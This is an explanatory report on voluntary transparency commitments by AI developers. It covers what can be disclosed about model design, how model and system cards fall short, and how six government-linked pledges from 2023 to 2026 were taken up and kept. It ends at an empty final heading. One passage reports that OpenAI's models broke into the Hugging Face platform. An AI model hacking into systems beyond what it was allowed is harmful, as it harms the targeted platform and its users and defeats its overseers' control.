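# Voluntary transparency commitments by AI developers about model design: do they work?

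## What developers can disclose about a model, and what a voluntary commitment is

A voluntary transparency commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to publish information about its models that the law does not require. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers have made such promises, some to governments and some in policies they wrote themselves. The promises concern foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used as the base for many products. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer-service tool may all run on the same foundation model, so a poor choice during its training can affect products whose makers had no say in that choice and may have had no way of knowing about it.

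Outsiders mostly want model design information, which covers a model's architecture, size, training data, training methods, training compute and built-in safeguards. Supporters of disclosure say it helps others find a model's weaknesses. Sceptics say competition will erode voluntary commitments to disclose, because a firm that publishes its methods helps its rivals. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how models are made.

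### How a foundation model is made

A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The network's architecture is how many layers it has, how they connect and what calculation each performs. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention gives more influence to the most relevant parts of the input. Developers train a model by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

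The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the web, and clean it by filtering out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they train a neural network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify (reinforcement learning). Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers then combine the model with other parts into a usable system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines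 several models with a chat interface and web access. Filters that block harmful requests are often part of the system rather than the model. Finally, developers release the system and monitor it.

Every stage produces something a developer could publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 such items as yes-or-no questions and scores developers on them. The table gives a selection, with the readers most likely to need each item.

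| Stage | What a developer could publish | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, licences, size, mix of languages, filtering methods | Authors and publishers looking for their own work; scientists checking whether test questions were in the data |
| Pre-training | Architecture, parameter count, compute, hardware, energy use | Regulators gauging scale; environmental researchers; rival developers |
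| Post-training | Training objectives, instructions to human workers, capabilities targeted | Safety researchers tracing a behaviour to its cause |
| System integration | System prompt, filters, measurements of how well the filters work | Businesses building on the model; security testers |
| Release and monitoring | Test results, change log, usage figures, incidents | Customers, policymakers, journalists |

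Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, shows how much a developer can disclose. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, training logs and intermediate versions of the model, along with the final weights. The larger version has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, chiefly weights), and its initial pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Shorter stages then used material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by long documents. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the training method.

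Outsiders can use these numbers to calculate how much compute training took. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Olmo 3 needed roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the commercial models that seem to use the most compute are also the most opaque about it, so outsiders have only estimates for those models. Olmo 3 shows that full disclosure is feasible, but it is weaker evidence about whether a company with a commercial lead would be willing to disclose as much.

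### The forms disclosure takes

A technical report, such as *Olmo 3*, is a long paper on how a developer built a model. Developers choose what to include, so another developer's report may contain little beyond test scores.

The model card has a template, which grew out of concern about bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) cited her case in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Its nine sections include basic details, intended uses, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The most important part is the results broken down by group. In the sample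 card for a smile detector, a much larger share of the "smiling" classifications were wrong for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* asks for much less information about design. Its template says that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and firms are not expected to reveal proprietary training techniques. The paper also acknowledges that a card is only as accurate as its author is honest. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) puts information about the data in a separate document, the data card, which covers how a dataset was collected and prepared.

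Real model cards fall short of even modest expectations. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej compared ten cards with published AI ethics guidelines in *Model Cards Revisited* (2025). All ten said something about the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none explained security measures against outside attack. Earlier studies had praised half of the cards, so the typical card is probably less detailed.

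A system card covers a model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. A card on the model alone could not show how they differ. System cards have also grown far beyond two pages, and the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has 319. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, though it had decided not to make that model generally available. The card includes tests of cybersecurity skills, a long assessment of the model's alignment and a section on users' experiences.

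These cards cover testing in detail but include little about design. *Claude Fable 5*, a web copy of the June card, describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Wan and colleagues also found that model cards and technical reports across the industry generally lack essential facts about the model itself. A developer can therefore keep a promise to publish a system card without disclosing the model's design.

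Published test results are also often incomplete. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting or the wording of the prompt.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

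Some developers release a model with open weights, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, though the release doesn't have to include the training data or code. Researchers can then inspect the model's internals, which is called white-box access. Customers of a closed model usually have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Publishing it takes little effort and may explain behaviour that people might otherwise attribute to training. The developer can change the prompt at any time, so a published copy can soon become outdated and mislead readers.

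Finally, a developer can report in confidence to a government. Officials may learn things that the public never will, but nobody else can check the report. European law tends to favor this approach. Wan and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act requires little public transparency from foundation model developers, and that the accompanying Code of Practice only encourages them to consider publishing what they document.

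No single document could serve everyone who could use this information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors want to know about financial risk, governments about effects on society, and AI researchers about safety and security. Benchmark scores that help a customer choose a model may be of no use to an investor. Developers can easily keep a promise of "transparency" that doesn't specify who the information is for or what decision it should inform, but it is hard for anyone to rely on such a promise.

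### Transparency and openness

People often use "transparency" and "openness" interchangeably. Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least a model's weights. A developer can offer either without the other. The business-software firm Writer keeps its weights closed but ranks near the top of their transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release weights and rank in the lower half.

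A model's weights are the result of training, but they reveal little about what went into it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe, because others can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. With only the weights, a developer who suspects that a model would be safer without the Reddit posts in its training data cannot test the idea, and a scientist cannot check whether the training data included a benchmark's answers.

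Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined in August 2026 came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source. Fuller releases exist outside this sample of prominent models, including Olmo 3. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code, and Marcus adds Nvidia's Nemotron.

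When developers withhold a model's data and code, people who build on it inherit decisions that nobody else can examine. This matters more because so many people build on so few models. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

### Three kinds of commitment

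Developers can disclose information about a model under a joint pledge to a government, their own policy, or simply by custom. These arrangements differ largely in who could complain if the disclosure stopped.

In a joint pledge, several developers sign a common text addressed to a government. Wan and colleagues count sixteen companies that signed the commitments made to the Biden administration. The government can later ask whether the companies kept their promises, and the common wording lets outsiders compare signatories. However, the text is usually vague because every signatory has to accept it.

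A firm's own policy is a promise that the firm drafts and publishes itself. Most safety frameworks are of this kind, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's system cards report on tests connected with that policy. Such a policy can be far more specific than a pledge, but the firm also interprets it and can amend it before a breach occurs.

Customary practice is disclosure that a developer never promised. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed to Wan and colleagues, for their index, how much compute it had used (6 × 10²³ FLOP), along with figures for energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, but it broke no promise unless it had committed to keep reporting them. Counting such lapses as broken commitments would exaggerate how often developers break their word, though a tally of formal promises alone would miss the lost information.

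Whether a commitment works depends partly on uptake, meaning how many developers sign it and produce the documents it requires. Compliance is separate from uptake and means how closely a developer's conduct matches what it promised, as far as outsiders can check. Uptake can be high even when compliance is poor, and compliance can be perfect because the developer promised almost nothing.

Voluntary commitments are not always clearly separate from law. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act binds them either way, and those that don't sign must show another way of complying with it.

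### Why publish, and why not

One argument for disclosure is that outsiders with different experience would notice things a developer's staff will miss. Buolamwini's discovery is a good example, but she made it by using the products, without any information about their design. It is therefore stronger evidence for letting outsiders test models than for publishing how firms build them.

People can hold a developer accountable to a safety policy only if they know what the policy is and what the developer did. The Open Source Initiative adds that partial disclosure creates mistrust, because outsiders don't know what a developer has withheld or why.

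Disclosing training data helps researchers interpret their experiments. Ettinger and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning experiments start from open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. If that data contained the test questions, spurious rewards can raise a model's score as much as rewards for correct answers. Researchers who cannot see the data therefore have trouble telling a real improvement from an artefact.

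Misuse is the most serious objection to disclosure, and it applies most strongly to open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, that users can remove safeguards more easily, and that no one monitors how the models are then used.

Firms also fear imitation. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for what a firm loses when information it publishes helps its rivals. Keeping a design secret gives only partial protection, because developers can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and the technique can work on closed models too.

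Disclosure can also expose developers to lawsuits. A list of training sources may help copyright plaintiffs, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues think that this litigation discourages openness about data, and that publishing risk assessments could likewise invite lawsuits from harmed customers.

These objections apply to different kinds of disclosure. Naming the sources of training data may bring a lawsuit but helps an attacker little, while releasing weights helps an attacker a great deal. A general verdict for or against transparency would therefore combine cases that have little in common.

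### From promise to repair

A promise of disclosure improves a model only if the developer publishes what it promised, someone outside reads the material closely and finds a flaw, and the developer or someone who builds on the model then fixes it. If the developer fails to publish, someone has to penalize it.

Even people who follow developers' disclosures closely may not read them in full. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, comes from a reader who goes through each new system card from the leading developers but skipped parts of the 319-page card for these two models. That card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also lists corrections dated two days after publication, including a revised description of one set of safeguards.

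Researchers who find a flaw in a model need to report it to someone who will act on it. Some developers run bug bounties, which pay for reported flaws. Some offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher who finds a problem may choose not to report it.

Developers can also fix a model's faults without having promised to. The first version of Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a comment is, handled the words "gay" and "lesbian" badly. Users noticed, and its developers published the methods they used to reduce the bias. Mitchell and colleagues tested a later version and got more even results. They suggest that a model card might have exposed the fault sooner, which is plausible but untested.

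Unless a statute or a court gives a voluntary promise legal force, a developer that breaks it faces only the consequences that customers, journalists, investors or a government choose to impose.

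## What developers have promised governments, and how far they delivered

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI developers joined six prominent sets of promises about how they would build, test and release their models. Governments sponsored five of them, and the sixth grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. None of the six is known to require a developer to disclose a model's architecture, training data or training compute. Most of the promises concern how developers handle risk, and duties to publish information are often a small part of a set.

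| Pledge | Who joined | What they agreed to make public | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests, societal risks | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | A safety framework for severe risks | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Answers to a questionnaire about their practices | April 2025 for the first round |
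| US pre-release review, June 2026 | Unknown | Nothing known; the government sees the model | Up to 30 days before release |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 companies | A roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Participants from at least six companies | Nothing specific | None |

### The White House commitments, July 2023

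The Biden administration obtained the first joint pledge from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The three-page text contained eight commitments. Signatories promised to have testers attack their models to find failures (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. The other commitments covered marking AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

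Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required signatories to publish anything. They would report each model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", its societal risks, the safety evaluations they had run, and the adversarial testing they had used to decide whether it was fit for release. They could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

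Such a report describes how a model behaved in tests but includes very little about how the developer built it. Adversarial testing may reveal something about built-in safeguards, but the commitment gets no closer to model design than that. A decent model card or system card would satisfy the commitment, and some signatories were already publishing those.

The July version of the pledge also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. On a literal reading, a company could release a weaker model to millions of people and owe no report on it. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of release. For the September signatories, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in firms that were never near the frontier but still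 left out their smaller releases.

The commitments had no reporting deadline. The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

### An audit of the sixteen signatories

The fullest check on the pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four university researchers. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage copied from the White House text, and scored 16 companies 1 or 0 on each. They used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.

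The researchers searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model.

Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored between 73% and 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores by commitment ranged from about 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images to 17% for securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Red-teaming and rewards for outside reports of flaws each averaged around 35%.

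Companies scored an average of about 64% on public reporting, the commitment that matters most for transparency. They were more willing to publish information that helps sell a model than information that helps outsiders check it. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, and fifteen listed inappropriate uses, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Anthropic was the only company to satisfy all seven reporting indicators. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, missed two, on limitations and appropriate uses.

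The main limit of the audit is that it treats undisclosed work as not done. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did what it promised but never wrote about it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, signatories had not promised to publish any evidence. A company with excellent security for its weights could score zero, and it might have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

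The limit matters more for some commitments than for others. It is serious for weight security, where the 17% score measures how much companies say about their security, which is weak evidence of how good it is. It hardly matters for public reporting, because a company that has not published its safety evaluations has not kept a promise to publish them, unless the researchers overlooked a document. It also matters little for bug bounties, where eight companies scored zero. A reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it, so a company has little reason to keep one secret.

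Other choices raised the scores. Half of the signatories made no audio or image models, so they automatically passed the indicators on marking such content. The eight that did make them averaged about 84%. Every company passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because all of them belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

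A separate check relied less on published documents and more on asking the companies directly. On the pledge's first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The companies had relatively little to show on disclosure even when invited to describe their efforts, so it is harder to blame the audit's weak results there on how it treated silence.

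Neither exercise can establish whether the pledge changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The researchers suspect that the first seven signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores largely reflect which companies found the pledge easy to sign. To show that the pledge had an effect, researchers would need a record of what each company did before signing, which the White House never asked for.

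### Why vague wording makes a pledge untestable

The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, about a quarter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the commitments and to large differences in how much detail the companies published.

The seventh commitment shows how hard it is to score a vague promise. Signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advancing privacy and to protecting children. To score the first of these, the researchers had to devise their own test, which required a company to identify such a team and its documents to show that the team has adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. A different test, such as counting staff or asking whether the team could stop a launch, might have produced a different list. A company that failed could reply that it had kept the promise as it understood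 it, and nobody could disprove that from the commitment's wording.

Even the more technical commitments are vague about effort: signatories promised internal and external red-teaming without saying how much they would do. Two contractors trying prompts for an afternoon would meet the commitment, as would forty specialists working for three months, although only the specialists are likely to find a subtle flaw.

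Companies that assess themselves against loosely worded commitments tend to conclude that they have complied. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it no credit for this because they read the commitment as covering information beyond what is public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic's web page is more useful because it lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it says fulfil them, so readers who disagree can see which actions to examine.

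Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, fit duties to each company's role, and require a public progress report, for instance after six months. They make the second recommendation because the 2023 commitment to guard model weights covered companies that largely do not develop models. Such tailoring is feasible, since Meta and Microsoft took on different duties, based on the platforms each runs, in a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse.

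### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, called for a specific document by a set date. Sixteen companies signed it at the AI Seoul Summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The signatories came from the United States, China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

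Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assesses those risks, at what threshold it would consider them intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. Signatories also promised to be open about how they put these commitments into practice, but a company can withhold information if it judges that publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

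A safety framework contains almost no information about model design. It is a policy for models in general, so a company can write one without mentioning the size, data or architecture of any model it has built. It does make the company's later conduct easier to judge, because outsiders can compare what the company did with a threshold it set in advance.

At least ten of the sixteen had published a framework by the end of February 2025. The dates matter as much as the total:

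| When | Signatories publishing their first framework |
|---|---|
| 2023, before the pledge | Anthropic (September), OpenAI (December) |
| May 2024, days before the summit | Google |
| Later in 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (as a draft) |

The pledge did not prompt the first two, and had little to do with Google's. But six companies published in the month of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Of the six pledges, this one provides the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can get companies to produce something they would otherwise have produced later or not at all. It probably worked mainly because it set a deadline and named a specific document, since several of the same companies had spent more than a year under the White House pledge, which did neither.

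As many as six signatories had no comparable framework by then, and the pledge included no penalty for this. These figures count only whether companies published a framework. A company can publish one on time and then depart from it or rewrite it, as several developers have done.

### The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's International Code of Conduct, produced under Japan's 2023 presidency, has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency reporting. Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign it as they had signed pledges to particular governments. There was therefore no list of firms to hold to it. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, launched a reporting framework to fill that gap.

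Participating organisations answer a questionnaire in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content. One question is whether they provide information about the sources of their training data. This comes closer than anything else in the six pledges to asking how developers built their models, but an organisation can answer it with a general description of its policy, without listing any sources.

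Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese technology and telecoms firms, and some much smaller participants that do not train frontier models. Common questions make the reports easier to compare than sixteen safety frameworks in different formats, but their quality depends on the respondent. The organisations write their own answers, which the OECD does not verify. Most questions concern processes, so a reader may learn that a company conducts red-teaming without learning what it found. Even a full set of well-written answers would therefore show only high uptake, not whether the organisations comply.

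### The review framework that the White House withheld

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 shifted the emphasis from publication to private government access. It gave officials 60 days to create a framework under which developers would submit certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before public release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), national security agencies would get early access to the models most capable in cybersecurity, but the government could not approve or block a launch.

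On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to discuss the draft AI model evaluation framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it. Only companies that might take part would know the details, and it was unclear whether the text was final. The draft was still unpublished in September.

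Outsiders have no text of the 2026 framework to quote, whereas they can at least quote a vaguely worded promise and argue about what it means. They cannot tell which models qualify, what officials test for, what a developer should do if officials find a problem, or whether a company that skips the review has broken its word. They also don't know which companies have agreed to the framework, because attending the August meeting does not show that a company agreed to anything. Wang and colleagues could assemble 480 judgements from three loosely worded pages, but nobody could do the same for this framework.

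Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, called the decision "baffling" and objected to relying on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also means that smaller and open-source developers cannot prepare for a review whose terms only the largest companies know, and that customers cannot interpret a developer's statement that its model has been reviewed. Members of Congress drafting their own rules for frontier AI would be unable to learn from these.

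There is a reasonable case for withholding part of the text. A list of the exact hacking tasks that worry officials could guide attackers, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. Companies may also speak more frankly when they know their rivals will not read their submissions. Forlini could not establish whether national security was the reason for withholding the text. These arguments support keeping test details and results confidential, but they are much weaker for the eligibility rules, the stages of the review and the consequences of a bad result, which the government could publish without revealing the tests.

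Developers may feel they have little choice about joining the voluntary review after what happened to Anthropic. In June the government placed export controls on the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. Officials then worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Because of this pressure, the review may achieve more than a purely voluntary scheme would, and officials with access to a model may find flaws that no published document would reveal. But as far as anyone can tell, the review gives the public no information about model design.

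### The Joint Commitment, September 2026

Trump hosted the leaders of major AI companies at the White House on 29 September 2026 and published a new agreement the same day. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which some reports list under SpaceX) signed it. Eleven of the sixteen companies behind the 2023 pledge, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

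The agreement has four points, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) and give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside parties would assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress. The hacking clause was topical because OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

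The September text contained no dates. In early December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene the board committee.

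These items are easier to check than anything in the 2023 pledge, since a company will either have an auditor on 1 January or not. But the deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, and Stan points out that there is no date by which they must finish. A signed contract would be enough, even if the first inspection took place a year later. None of the five items includes publishing the auditor's findings or the internal standards the auditor would presumably use to assess the company. Only the roadmap involves a public announcement, and it would describe planned controls but would not have to explain how any existing model works.

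For someone who wants to examine model design, the Joint Commitment offers less than the White House pledge of three years earlier, which required reports on individual models. Its supporters could argue, quite plausibly, that a competent auditor with access to the company's staff and systems will learn far more than readers of a model card. But the benefit depends on whom the auditor reports to and whether anyone outside the company hears about a bad result, and the published deadlines specify neither.

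Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* later described the deadlines as binding but said the consequences of missing one were unknown. All six signatories have accepted the dates, but the first is at the end of December 2026, so there is no record of compliance to assess yet.

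### The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026

King Charles met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in talks with the participants and published them on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the talks as confidential. The principles include statements that AI is an engine of human progress, that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and that people must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The principle on disclosure is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

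That phrase could mean several things. A company might satisfy it by telling users they are talking to a machine, publishing a system card, disclosing its training data, or building models whose internal workings scientists can interpret. The first takes almost no effort, while nobody yet knows how to do the last reliably for a large model. A company that did only the first could still say it had honoured the principle. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* likewise complains that almost any product could pass because nobody has defined the test.

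Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says, citing Politico's reporting, that each principle comes with practical implications. The accountability principle, for example, calls for a human to hear appeals wherever AI contributes to high-stakes decisions in areas such as health, education and justice. That is specific enough for a journalist to check, but there are no penalties and no body is responsible for monitoring companies.

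It is unclear which companies, if any, have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes participants from those companies, Amazon and others only as contributors to the text. KBY Technologies relays a report that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". Any count of uptake would depend on whether it includes companies that support the principles without signing them.

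The Ditchley Foundation states that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and Hassabis praised them for looking beyond regulation to questions of value, so it would be unfair to judge them mainly as a failed disclosure rule. As Thesis9 suggests, their practical use is that campaigners and politicians can later quote them against a company that endorsed them. The passage on human appeals is more useful for this than the one on transparency, because a company that removes such an appeal has visibly done something it agreed people should be protected from.

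### Pledges as prototypes for law

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that the alternative was usually nothing. The White House had its first seven signatories in July 2023, months after GPT-4 appeared. The six companies of the Joint Commitment agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing it. Congress, meanwhile, remained at an impasse. Duball recounts that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. A statute with the same ideas would have been much harder to replace than a report.

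The flexibility of voluntary commitments is useful when nobody knows which rules work. Wang and colleagues, though critical of the companies, grant that voluntary measures let firms try different ways of meeting a goal and aim at something other than avoiding legal risk. Such measures can also apply across countries with different legal systems, which matters for companies that release the same model everywhere. On this view, companies try out a practice, people find its flaws, and legislators then write the version that works into law. The companies that signed in 2023 accepted something like this sequence, since their commitments were to last until regulation replaced them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly called the Joint Commitment "a start".

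Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, gives a qualified version of this defence for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He regards the agreement as a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation is a different goal from a prototype for legislation, because it can succeed without a law ever following, as long as the pledge lasts.

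Critics doubt that laws will follow the voluntary commitments. Duball calls the Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, and a stopgap can take away the pressure to pass that legislation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC, according to Thesis9, that recent cyber-attacks show companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens.

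Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to one clear success, the safety framework. A few companies first wrote these frameworks as their own policies. At Seoul, companies promised to produce them by a set date, and the EU's code of practice and some state laws later made them a formal requirement. By the time lawmakers took up the idea, they could read a range of published examples and see which parts companies had left vague.

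A voluntary pledge is useful as a prototype for legislation only if somebody records how it worked, and the record-keeping has mostly been poor. No government arranged to monitor the 2023 commitments, so the first comprehensive assessment came two years later, from academics who relied on what the companies had chosen to post online. The Joint Commitment could do better if the auditors' reports reach the people who write the rules. The June 2026 review framework is the least promising of the six in this respect, because only its participants have read the text, so legislators cannot improve on it.

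## How much is published about model design

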